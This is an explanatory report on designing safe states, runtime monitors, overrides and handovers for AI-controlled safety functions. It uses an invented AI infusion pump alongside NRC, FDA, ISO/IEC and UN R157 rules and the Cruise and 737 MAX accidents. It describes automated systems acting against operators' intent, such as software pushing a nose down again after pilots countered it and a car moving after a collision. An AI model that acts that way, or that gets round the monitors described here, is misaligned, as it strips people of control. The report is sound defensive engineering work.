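NRC never fully trusted the standard's times. In *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards repeated its 1995 advice against relying on the 1994 edition, because the committee could not review the technical basis. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) accepts the standard's way of breaking a task into parts but warns that the times were validated on analogue controls. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear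 Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track time limits, and an ANS chart lists it as reaffirmed in 2024.

One software defect in a digital control system can disable several safety systems at once and leave the operators as the backup. In 2008 an industry white paper argued that two separate alarms would let operators begin the emergency procedure with almost no time for diagnosis. In response, NRC (2008) called instant diagnosis unrealistic because such a failure would set off a cascade of alarms. The staff also objected to the assumption that a failed display fails completely. Operators may take longer to recognise a partly wrong screen than a blank one, and a learned controller is more likely to produce a partly wrong screen.

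NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) announced a new appendix on such backup actions in the agency's standard review plan. In 2016, NRC replaced it with a version for manual safety actions in general. Under that version, a plant estimates the time available and the time its crews need, has a separate group check the estimates, tests the crews on a full simulator, and then monitors whether they keep the skill. Every crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. If the margin is under 30 minutes, NRC looks more closely and expects at least two methods of checking. The pump has six minutes in total, so its maker should expect to do at least as much.

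The guidance sets no ratio, but one margin it accepts is the longest time people would need to recover from any single credible error. For example, the nurse might first blame a kinked sensor line and lose 120 seconds. The total would then be 270 seconds by day, which still fits into 360, but 380 at night, which does not. If recovery took 80 seconds, the night shift would pass this test but fail the ratio of 2, so the maker should choose the rule before seeing the results.

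NRC's 1997 notice describes two plants that relied on operators without properly establishing that they could act in time. Prairie Island found that an emergency water intake could not supply enough water after an earthquake, so it planned for operators to shut off non-essential cooling. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would survive for an hour. NRC took enforcement action. At Salem, a new procedure left operators 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to another water source. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the valve failure that made the task hardest, and the analysis did not allow for operator errors.

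### How much risk a person can remove

Most products have several safeguards, called layers of protection, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Draft NRC guidance, reproduced with an engineer's objections in Scarola (2020), *Comments on BTP 7-19 Revision 8 Draft*, describes four layers in a nuclear plant: the normal controls, the system that shuts the reactor down, the equipment that cools and contains it, and the displays and manual controls that operators use. The displays and manual controls have to be independent of the other layers, so that a failure that requires operators to act doesn't also cut off their information.

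To estimate the remaining risk, analysts multiply the yearly rate of dangerous faults by the chance that each layer misses one. In process industries such as chemicals and oil refining, they conventionally assume that a person responding to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, however good the training, so the response reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. This is a rule of thumb for plant operators, so it is only a working assumption for a nurse.

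NRC's *Item B-17*, an analysis of whether to automate more operator actions, used figures more favorable to operators. It assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 times in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. These figures were also assumptions, and NRC described the uncertainties as very large, but they suggest that time pressure matters a good deal. The nurse's six minutes all fall within the stressful period.

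For the pump, again with invented numbers, suppose that the controller develops a dangerous fault 0.5 times a year, the runtime monitor misses 1 in 100, and the nurse misses 1 in 10 of those that get past the monitor:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 harmful events a year

That is one event in 2,000 years for a single pump. A maker with 1,000 pumps in use should expect one every two years.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the nurse is no more likely to miss a fault when the monitor has missed it. This assumption is false if the monitor also sounds the alarm, because the nurse gets no cue when the monitor misses a fault, and the nurse's chance of missing it approaches 1 instead of 0.1. The alarm therefore has to come from separate equipment, and even then a shared failure could defeat both layers.

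The night shift also raises the estimate. If half of the faults occur at night and the maker claims no credit for the nurse then, the total is 0.00025 by day plus 0.0025 by night, or 0.00275 a year. That is 5.5 times the original estimate, and about 90% of it comes from the night hours, when the nurse is too slow.

### Who should have the last word

These figures seem to favour automatic protection, and some engineers conclude that people should not be able to defeat it easily. A car's automatic emergency braking acts in the last moments before a collision, when most drivers could no longer respond. The computers in Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners normally block commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft, since a startled pilot may pull too hard on the controls. A nuclear reactor trips, or shuts down, without an operator's approval. Under guidance the NRC quoted in 1997, "operator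 action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection", although operators may still put the plant into a safe condition themselves.

Manual safeguards can add new ways to fail, so the NRC is concerned about operator errors as well as slowness. At Prairie Island, it objected that operators who isolated the wrong equipment, or forgot to isolate the right equipment, could cause an accident that nobody had analysed.

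Defenders of human authority reply that automatic protection can be wrong too. The draft guidance in Scarola's comments deals at length with "spurious operations", in which a digital system takes a protective action when none is needed. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software acting on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The pilots needed to override that system quickly. Boeing's 777 offers a compromise. Its controls grow heavier near the limits of safe flight, but a pilot can still exceed those limits by applying more force. Carmakers likewise usually let a driver cancel emergency braking by steering or pressing hard on the accelerator. The review by O'Hara and Higgins pointed out that people are also there to handle events that no designer foresaw. A protection that nobody can override keeps them from doing so.

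Automation is worth adding only up to a point. The NRC estimated in 1982 that automating more operator actions across 143 reactors would cost $72 million and prevent less than one core melt per million reactor-years. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, concluding that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had addressed the concern. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed.

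Much of this dispute depends on whether the automatic action is safe when it is mistaken. An unnecessary reactor trip interrupts electricity generation, so preventing operators from cancelling it does little harm. But a mistaken nose-down command near the ground can kill everyone on board an aircraft. The pump is more like the aircraft than the reactor, because no single dose is safe for every patient.

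It helps to set separate limits for the AI and the person. The pump's monitor can enforce a dose cap that the AI can never bypass but the nurse can exceed after a deliberate second step, because some patients need unusually high doses. The nurse keeps final authority over the AI, and the monitor has final control only for the minutes before the nurse can respond. This arrangement also fits Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not prohibit a conventional safeguard from acting before a person does.

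### Choosing between approval, veto, takeover and automatic action

A maker can put each safety decision through these questions in order:

1. **On the worst credible shift, is the time available at least twice the time required?** If not, the product has to act automatically, and the person takes over afterwards. A maker may choose another margin but needs a reason for it.
2. **Can the person tell that the AI is wrong from information that doesn't come from the AI?** If not, the person's authority is nominal until the maker adds another measurement or an automatic safeguard.
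3. **Is it safe to wait for an answer, and is the decision rare?** If so, require approval.
4. **Is it safe to wait for a short time, with the person already watching?** If so, offer a veto, and keep it open for at least twice as long as the person needs to judge the proposal.
5. **If none of these settles it,** let the AI work alone within fixed limits and request a takeover when it nears them, with an automatic action ready in case nobody comes.

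A new target blood pressure for the pump needs the nurse's approval, since the old target can stay in force until the nurse has time to consider the change. When a patient is recovering and the nurse is at the bedside, the AI can lower the dose step by step, giving the nurse time to veto each step. A veto period doesn't suit a large increase for a patient whose pressure is falling. The pump could announce the increase, but the patient can't wait for the period to end, so the AI would have to make the increase without waiting, within the monitor's cap.

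If the sensor signal is slowly getting worse, the pump can ask the nurse to take over, as long as it asks at least 520 seconds before harm would occur, based on the night shift's figures. Internal bleeding fails the second question because it doesn't show up in the pressure reading, so the maker has to add another measurement before it can rely on the nurse.

The sudden drop in dose fails the first question at night. The pump cannot detect how many nurses are on duty, so it should respond automatically at all hours. If the maker can't find an automatic response that stays safe for long enough, the hospital needs more night staff or should not run the AI at night.

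## Designing the safe state and the switch into it

The pump needs a safe state that lasts until the night nurse can act, and a reliable way to enter it. To design both, the maker lists the situations the pump can be in, names a safe state for each, works out how long that state stays safe, and defines what triggers the switch into it.

### A safe state for each situation

The list has to cover the patient's condition as well as broken parts. Norepinephrine's label gives different instructions for stopping the drug in normal use and after an overdose, so one safe state can't serve both. A first version for the pump might look like this. The limits and times are invented, except for the one to two minutes norepinephrine takes to wear off.

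| Situation | Safe state | How long it stays safe | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller stops sending doses | Hold the last verified dose, switch to a second sensor, sound an alarm | 15 minutes | No valid command for 60 seconds |
| The controller cuts the dose sharply | The same | 15 minutes | A cut of more than 20% in one cycle, or 40% in ten minutes |
| The pressure sensor fails | The same | 15 minutes | A frozen or missing signal |
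| The patient is getting far too much drug | Stop the flow, then restart at a low dose | 1 minute | Both sensors show a dangerously high pressure |
| The patient may be bleeding | Hold the dose and call the nurse urgently | Unknown | The dose has risen by half in 20 minutes while the pressure stayed level |
| The pump's motor fails | None in this pump, so a second pump must take over | 1 to 2 minutes at most | The motor doesn't turn on command |

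The pump changes sensors even when the controller seems to be at fault. A controller that cuts the dose may be responding correctly to a sensor that reads too high, and the pump can't determine in time which one is at fault.

The last two rows show where the pump has no adequate safe state. If the motor has failed, a command to hold the dose does nothing. For bleeding, "unknown" means the maker can't rely on the hold and needs another measurement or a person at the bedside.

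A safe state with a time limit also needs a plan for when the limit runs out, because otherwise it only postpones the harm. The pump could call a second nurse after three minutes and the ward's emergency team after six, then switch to a simple backup controller after fifteen.

### The Cruise accident

A product can also enter the wrong safe state because it misreads the situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

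The main public record is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a Californian regulator. It deals mostly with what the company told officials, but the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes separately. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
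|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound while it is moving |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
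| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either pulling out of traffic or staying where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the car had misjudged where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position.

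Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so a list of possible component failures would not have included this accident. The car reached a tolerable state when it stopped, but left that state a twentieth of a second later. Koopman argues that it should at least have waited for permission from the remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact. They might still have made the wrong decision, but they could see and hear that something was badly wrong.

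The car finally stopped because of wheel slip, a signal that didn't depend on how the software interpreted the collision. Without that signal, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A maker should build in at least one such trigger, and it should act quickly. Here the car took another three seconds to stop.

Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay stopped. But a stopped car can cause another collision or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews, and Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets there during a power cut in 2025.

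The industry calls the goal of the pull-over a "minimal risk condition", which obscures this problem. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option. UN driving rules use a similar term for the manoeuvre. After a collision that may have involved a pedestrian, the better default is to stay still and let a person decide when to move, because moving safely depends on the car having correctly detected where everyone is.

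### Stopping, holding or carrying on

Makers can choose among five broad responses to a failure:

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Easy to build and test, and right for most saws and robot arms | Harmful when someone depends on the function |
| Hold the last good output | Needs no working AI and avoids a sudden change | Conditions change, and the output may already be wrong |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Keeps responding, by rules that engineers can check | Needs a trustworthy sensor and its own testing |
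| Reduce operation | Keeps part of the benefit and lowers the risk | People may not notice the change, and the remaining part must be sound |
| Switch to a full duplicate | Loses no performance and gives people more time | Costs the most, and similar duplicates can fail together |

Whether holding the dose is safe depends on which dose the pump holds. If the controller has been wrongly lowering the dose for twenty minutes, the most recent dose is also wrong. The maker could define the "last verified dose" as the latest one at which both sensors agreed and the pressure stayed in range for five minutes. That definition still fails when a patient is bleeding internally and the pressure stays in range because the dose is too high.

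A simpler controller is better than holding if the AI has failed but the sensor is sound. If the sensor is suspect, holding is safer, because the simpler controller will respond to false readings just as the AI did.

In reduced operation, the pump's AI could make only small changes on its own and need approval for larger ones. This is reasonable when an input is getting less reliable but hasn't failed. It makes less sense after the AI has ordered a dangerous dose, because its small changes may be wrong too.

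A second copy of the same AI protects against processor failure, but it would miss the bleeding just as the first copy did. Duplication is worthwhile mainly when no simpler state stays safe for long enough, as with the pump's motor.

### What FDA expects of a fallback mode

FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance on closed-loop medical devices covers these choices in detail. Its term "fallback mode", for the state a device enters after detecting a fault, comes from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for medical closed-loop controllers.

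Under FDA's requirements, a device should have entrance criteria, meaning the information about the patient, the device and the surroundings that it needs before automatic control starts. The pump could require two working sensors and the current dose, entered by the nurse, before it starts. The device should also give the user enough information to manage the patient safely when automatic control ends.

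In FDA's example, a sensor disconnects from a device that delivers a drug. The device alerts the user and continues delivery at a predetermined level. Engineers call this open-loop delivery because the dose no longer depends on measurements. The screen should show how much drug the patient has received, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem.

A predetermined level suits norepinephrine less well than some other drugs, because the dose needed varies widely between patients and can change within an hour for the same patient. The nurse would have to keep updating the predetermined level, whereas the pump updates the last verified dose automatically.

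FDA also recommends that the fallback mode not hinder the user from taking over. The maker should consider how fast people react, whether they can reach the necessary controls, and what training they need. A pump that locked its screen for a two-minute self-test after a fault would use up almost half of the night nurse's 260 seconds.

FDA refers makers to a separate international standard for alarms and counts any alert meant to control a risk as an alarm, even if the maker calls it a notification. Some warnings should come before the fallback, for example when a device has delivered its maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching the target.

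FDA also warns that automatic control can hide a patient's decline, as the pump does when it raises the dose to offset internal bleeding. With manual dosing, the falling pressure would set off the bedside monitor, or the nurse would notice having to raise the dose repeatedly. FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. The pump's table includes a bleeding trigger for this reason.

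Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Suppose the pump limits the amount of drug given per hour, and the nurse has given a third of that limit by hand from the reserve pump. A controller without this information could let the patient receive a third more than the limit. The pump should also wait for several minutes of steady readings before it offers to resume, or a loose cable could switch it in and out of automatic control repeatedly.

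The guidance gives no specific advice on machine learning, but it calls for makers to describe the model and its training, and to explain how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. A maker can do all of this and still not know how to detect a wrong dose from a controller when none of its parts has failed.

### How insulin pumps fall back

Automated insulin pumps revert to manual mode when automatic control can't continue. FDA's February 2026 clearance of Medtronic's SmartGuard software, reproduced by Innolitics, describes both modes. In automatic mode, the software adjusts the background insulin every five minutes based on glucose sensor readings and can add correction doses. In manual mode, the pump delivers background insulin at rates preset for the user, who decides on every extra dose with the help of a calculator.

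A simple protection can keep running in manual mode. It suspends insulin if the user's glucose reaches a chosen lower limit, or if the software predicts it will within 30 minutes. The suspension lasts at least 30 minutes and at most two hours, unless the user ends it sooner. The two-hour maximum matters because a person with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for long.

This is a good model for a safe state, with a defined trigger, a maximum duration and a person who can cancel it. But a safe state is easier to design for an insulin pump than for the blood-pressure pump, because insulin acts slowly and users know their own manual settings. SmartGuard also uses adaptive control, an established technique for tuning a controller as it runs, so it doesn't show how to catch the errors of a model trained on patient records.

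Some newer insulin pumps have no screen, and users control them through an app. Their makers have to plan for a lost phone or a flat battery, which could remove the manual controls just when the user needs them.

The US regulation for these controllers requires makers to keep treatment safe when communication fails and when it resumes. Tests must show that the system handles and records events during the outage, such as a blocked tube. Problems that arise when communication resumes are easy to overlook. If the blood-pressure pump's network stalls for two minutes, the controller's old commands may all arrive at once when the network recovers. The pump should discard any command more than one 30-second cycle old.

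### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Before a product can fall back, something has to detect the problem. The most detailed international guidance on doing this for AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes three designs, which makers can combine:

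- a non-AI backup that takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions
- a supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits
- several AI components whose outputs the system compares or combines

The pump's runtime monitor uses the first two. In every cycle, it works like this:

1. The AI controller proposes a dose.
2. The monitor reads the sensors itself and checks that the signals are recent and plausible.
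3. It compares the proposed dose with the cap and with the limits on how fast the dose may fall.
4. If the dose passes, the monitor sends it to the motor.
5. If the dose fails, the monitor sends the last verified dose, switches sensors and sounds the alarm.

The motor accepts commands only from the monitor, so the controller can't bypass it. If the monitor stops sending signals, a timer in the motor unit continues the last dose and sounds a separate alarm. Because the monitor is a short conventional program, engineers can test it by established methods.

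The limits are hard to choose. If they are very tight, the AI can do little more than the limiter would do alone, and the maker loses the benefit of using AI, but loose limits let harmful doses through. The report's solution is to make the limits depend on the system's current state, using "barrier functions" from control theory. Engineers calculate the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. The AI can act freely inside that set, and the monitor steps in at its edge.

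For the pump, a much simplified version is:

lowest safe trigger pressure = harmful pressure + (rate of fall × delay)

Suppose the night nurse's alarm sounds at a blood pressure of 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and harm occurs at 50. If the pressure takes 360 seconds to fall from 65 to 50, it drops by 2.5 mmHg a minute. The monitor might take 30 seconds to restore the dose, and the dose another 90 seconds to work, for a total delay of two minutes. The monitor must therefore start the switch at 50 + (2.5 × 2) = 55 mmHg or above. If it started at 50, the pressure would reach 45 before the drug took effect.

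Checking the dose command is faster than waiting for the pressure to change, because the monitor can block a bad dose before it reaches the patient. The pressure limit is still useful as a second check, since a slow series of small dose cuts might pass every dose rule.

### What should trigger the switch

A timeout is the easiest trigger to build. The pump allows two missed cycles, or 60 seconds, before it holds the dose. A shorter timeout would cause more false alarms from brief delays, but a longer one would give a problem more time to grow before the alarm sounds.

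Sensor disagreement is also simple to detect but harder to resolve, because two conflicting readings show that one is wrong but not which. A third sensor allows a majority vote but adds another device attached to the patient. Two are enough for the pump because it can hold the dose for fifteen minutes without identifying the correct reading.

Inputs unlike the training data are much harder to recognise. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially when there are many inputs. A young patient, a normal pressure and a high dose may each be common in the records but rarely occur together. Anomaly detectors therefore compare whole patterns, including how the readings change over time. But they won't flag a bleeding patient as unusual if the records include many bleeding patients whose doctors raised the dose.

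The maker also can't rely on the AI's own measure of confidence. According to the same text, classifiers, a common kind of AI model, often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence. Low confidence can be a useful extra trigger, but the system should still run the other checks when confidence is high.

False alarms limit how sensitive any trigger can be. The pump makes 2,880 dose decisions a day. If an anomaly detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, it causes about three false alarms a day for each patient, or nearly 30 on a ward with ten pumps. Nurses would soon learn to silence them. The maker could require three unusual cycles in a row, but that takes 90 seconds and prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the cycles were independent, because a patient who looks unusual in one cycle will probably look unusual in the next.

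### The standards and their successors

TR 5469 also helps a maker judge how much a monitor can achieve. It sorts AI by how directly the AI affects safety, from level A1, where it can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system, to level D, where it can't affect the safety function at all. The report also sorts AI into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I. Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared in 2024. Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III.

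The pump's controller is at level A1 because it sets the dose. Adding a monitor doesn't move it to level D, since doses under the monitor's cap can still do harm. The maker therefore has to show, with additional testing and safeguards, that the controller belongs in Class II. At every level except D, the scheme assumes that learning has finished before use, so a controller that kept learning from patients on the ward would fall outside it.

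ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440. TR 5469 only describes methods, but the new Part 1 will set requirements, including for non-AI safety functions around AI systems, according to DIN's outline of it, *Artificial intelligence*. The British standards body BSI adds that the document will consider how security threats affect safety. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. ISO published a separate document for carmakers, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024.

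The engineering association IEEE (2024) published a broader standard, IEEE 7009, in July 2024. It covers fail-safe design in all kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The project outline in *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* calls for a scale, running from weak to strong, on which engineers can rate how safely a system fails. It also covers how to certify the rating and how to raise a low one. Such a scale could help a hospital compare two pumps that are both described as fail-safe.

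In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, working group chair Wallace describes the standard as a framework of requirements and notes that it is free to read. In November 2024, IEEE approved a follow-on project about intervening when an autonomous system behaves abnormally in service. The pump's maker can't use a standard this general to determine how long a held dose stays safe, because that depends on the drug and the patient.

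### What the safe state gains at night

In this invented example, the pump's monitor enters the safe state by restoring the last verified dose, switching to the second sensor and sounding the alarm. The patient therefore does not stay on the reduced dose while the nurse works out what is wrong, and the time from alarm to harm increases from 360 to 900 seconds. The night nurse still needs 260 seconds, so the ratio of time available to time required rises from about 1.4 to about 3.5. By day it rises from 2.4 to 6.

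Holding the dose without the second sensor would keep the patient safe for only 600 seconds. The night ratio would be 2.3, which exceeds the maker's minimum of 2. But if the nurse first has to finish a four-minute sterile procedure and then loses two minutes by blaming a kinked sensor line, the response takes 260 + 240 + 120 = 620 seconds, which is 20 seconds too long.

The second sensor adds five minutes because it lets the monitor check whether the held dose is still working and, if necessary, correct it by one small fixed step. The nurse then has 280 seconds to spare after both delays. This makes the nurse a credible safeguard on both shifts, as long as the monitor, the second sensor and the alarm all work when the controller fails.

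### The cost of a shared part

The earlier estimate of 0.0005 harmful events a year for each pump holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Now suppose that the controller, the monitor and the alarm share a power supply, and that 2% of the controller's 0.5 dangerous faults a year come from a problem there. The monitor can't act and the nurse gets no warning, so every one of these faults causes harm:

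0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 harmful events a year

That is 20 times the earlier figure. With 1,000 pumps in use, the maker should expect ten such events a year, compared with one every two years from all other causes.

Improving the monitor would barely help. If it missed only 1 fault in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the original 0.0005 would fall to 0.00005, but the 0.01 from the shared power supply would stay the same. To reduce the shared failures to 0.0005, the maker would have to cut their share from 2% to 0.1%.

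Shared parts are often less obvious than a power supply. Both sensors may send their readings through one circuit board, or the monitor and the controller may use the same software to convert units. If a technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty instrument, they will show the same wrong pressure. The maker can look for shared dependencies by listing everything each safeguard needs to work, including people and maintenance tools, and marking whatever appears more than once.

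The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the safeguards differently as well as separately. TR 5469 suggests different teams, training data, hardware and types of sensor. If the pump's first sensor is a line in an artery, the second could be an inflatable arm cuff, which a kink in the line wouldn't affect. The cuff gives readings less often, so the maker would have to allow for that delay when setting the trigger pressure.

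TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to show that duplicate neural networks have no failures in common. This is weaker evidence than physical separation, because a simulation covers only the failures that someone thought to include. A separate battery for the monitor, the second sensor and the alarm is easier to check. If the battery cut shared failures to 0.2% of faults, they would add 0.001 harmful events a year instead of 0.01.

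## Designing the override and the handover to a person

The safe state keeps the patient out of danger for up to fifteen minutes. After that, the patient's safety depends on whether the nurse can take control of the pump from the AI and run it by hand. The maker has to design the override, which replaces or cancels what the AI does, and the handover, which runs from the first warning to stable manual dosing.

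### What an override must do

An override has to take priority over the AI, work when the AI has failed, work without anyone's permission, show that it has taken effect, and be hard to trigger by accident.

To take priority over the AI, the nurse's command should go straight to the pump's motor unit, because the AI controller could delay or ignore a command sent to it as a request. The command also has to stay in force. If the pump treated the nurse's dose as one more input, it would replace that dose in the next 30-second cycle. On the 737 MAX, pilots could counter the faulty software with switches on the control column, but the software could push the nose down again five seconds after they let go. When the nurse sets a dose by hand, the pump should leave automatic control until the nurse switches it back on. When the nurse only refuses a single dose change, the pump could keep the old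 dose for ten minutes before the AI may propose the change again.

The pump described so far does not meet the second requirement. Its motor accepts commands only from the runtime monitor, so the nurse is locked out if the monitor fails. The nurse's controls therefore need their own wiring to the motor unit and should run on the separate battery. A physical knob and buttons are better than a touchscreen, which may freeze along with its software. Because this path bypasses the monitor, the motor unit needs a simple check of its own, such as requiring a second press for any dose above the cap, which would also catch large typing errors.

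Needing no permission means that the pump's override works without a password, a supervisor's code or the AI's agreement. Hospitals have good reasons to control who can change a drug dose, but a nurse who has forgotten a password still has to be able to act. The maker can require a login for actions that add risk, such as restarting the AI or changing the monitor's limits, while letting anyone at the bedside turn off automatic control.

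When a nurse overrides the AI, the pump should confirm it by displaying the flow calculated from the motor's measured rotation and stating plainly that the AI is off. If the pump displays the dose the nurse has just entered, it can mislead the nurse when the motor has jammed. A similar display misled operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A control-room light went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but it had stuck open.

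Protecting a control against accidental use also slows deliberate use, so the protection should match the harm an accident would do. One press is enough to leave automatic control, because doing so by mistake does little harm. The pump holds the last verified dose and sounds an alarm. Stopping the flow by mistake is far more dangerous, so that button could sit under a cover and need a two-second hold.

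### Protecting the override from tampering

An override also gives attackers a way to take control of the product. In July 2015, the FDA urged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital's network could control the pump and change the dose.

The simplest protection is to accept manual commands only from the controls on the pump itself. If the hospital wants remote access, the maker could limit the network link to displaying data and calling for help. Makers that also want a remote stop should authenticate each command and let it do no more than put the pump into its hold, so that a forged command would cause a nuisance alarm instead of an overdose. The bedside controls must keep working when the hospital's login server is down. Otherwise an attacker could disable the override by disabling the server.

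Users tamper too, usually for convenience. Some Tesla drivers have hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would detect a hand. On a ward, someone might tape down the button that silences an alarm. Designers can prevent this by making the pump count a press only once the button is released. The pump can also record every override and silenced alarm, so that the hospital can see where people are working around the design.

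### How a car hands over to its driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, contains the most detailed public rules for a handover. These systems steer, accelerate and brake at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it does the driving and must handle every situation, including its own failures. Driver assistance, by contrast, supports a driver without replacing one, according to the UN rules published on EUR-Lex.

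The handover begins when the system issues a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as the exit the driver needs to take, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver does nothing. For a failure or an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The demand needs a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must escalate and, if the car is moving, include vibration.

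The car has to switch off any film or game on its own displays as soon as it issues a transition demand. The rule doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand. Long before any demand, the system also has to check that the driver could respond. It issues a demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver is judged unavailable, the system gives a distinctive warning and, after 15 seconds, issues a transition demand.

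Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep just after blinking and moving can count as available for another 30 seconds. This does no harm if nothing happens on the road, because the car is still driving itself. But if the system has to hand over control during that time, the driver will be asleep, and the system will detect this only from the lack of a response.

The regulation tests the driver's understanding only indirectly. A driver counts as attentive if their gaze is mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head is turned towards the driving task. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) shows that a driver can meet this standard and still fail to act. In the study, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it met an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one crashed although they were looking at the obstacle, which they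 had expected the car to deal with. A camera would have classed them all as attentive. However, supervising a car is a different job from resuming control after a warning, and a loud demand to take over would probably have helped some of them.

**Action.** The driver can take over by steering, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by pressing the off switch. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. The regulation applies most of the override requirements above, with its own compromises:

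| Control | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Steering wheel | Overrides the system above a threshold of force and duration, which must vary with factors including the driver's attentiveness |
| Brake | Overrides the system if the driver brakes harder than it does, or holds the car at a standstill |
| Accelerator | May override the system, but must not make it break the regulation's other requirements |
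| Off switch | Always visible, and protected by, for example, a double press or a long press; the driver must have control of the steering when the system switches off |
| Any of the driving controls | The system may weaken or ignore the input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision |

The regulation sets no figure for the steering threshold, so the manufacturer chooses one and has to justify it to the testing body. A low threshold lets a knee against the wheel switch the system off, while a high one forces a frightened driver to turn the wheel hard to take over.

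The function in the last row limits the driver's authority. It can prevent a swerve into the next lane when a driver wakes suddenly, but it relies on the same sensors and software that may have caused the problem. If the car wrongly detects a vehicle alongside, it could resist a driver who is steering around a real obstacle. The pump's dose cap is easier to justify because the nurse can exceed it with a second press. A driver has no time to confirm a steering input, so the manufacturer needs strong evidence that the system rarely suppresses a correct one.

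After the automation switches off, the car must not automatically switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed, since the driver might then believe that they had full control, or that they had none. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking and stability control stay on. In the driving simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), people needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering settled. They controlled the car better when they could predict the switch.

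The night nurse goes through the same steps in 260 seconds. In an invented breakdown, the nurse takes 40 seconds to notice the alarm and reach the bedside, 160 to understand what is wrong, and 60 to take over and set the dose. The new dose needs another 90 seconds to show in the patient's pressure, so the nurse has stable control only after 350 seconds. Including this delay lowers the ratio of available time (900 seconds) to time needed from about 3.5 to about 2.6, still above the maker's minimum of 2. Because understanding the problem is by far the longest step, a screen that names the likely fault and shows the last hour of doses would save more time than a louder alarm.

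### What happens if the driver doesn't respond

If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop. It may start this immediately if the car or the system has a severe failure, but otherwise must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It may brake harder for a very brief jolt to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure.

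At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second. If it keeps that speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes steadily at the limit, the sequence is:

| Time after the demand | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | First warning, and the displays stop showing other content | 0 m |
| 4 seconds | Latest moment for the warning to escalate | 144 m |
| 10 seconds | Earliest start of the manoeuvre, with hazard lights | 361 m |
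| 19 seconds | The car is stationary | 524 m |

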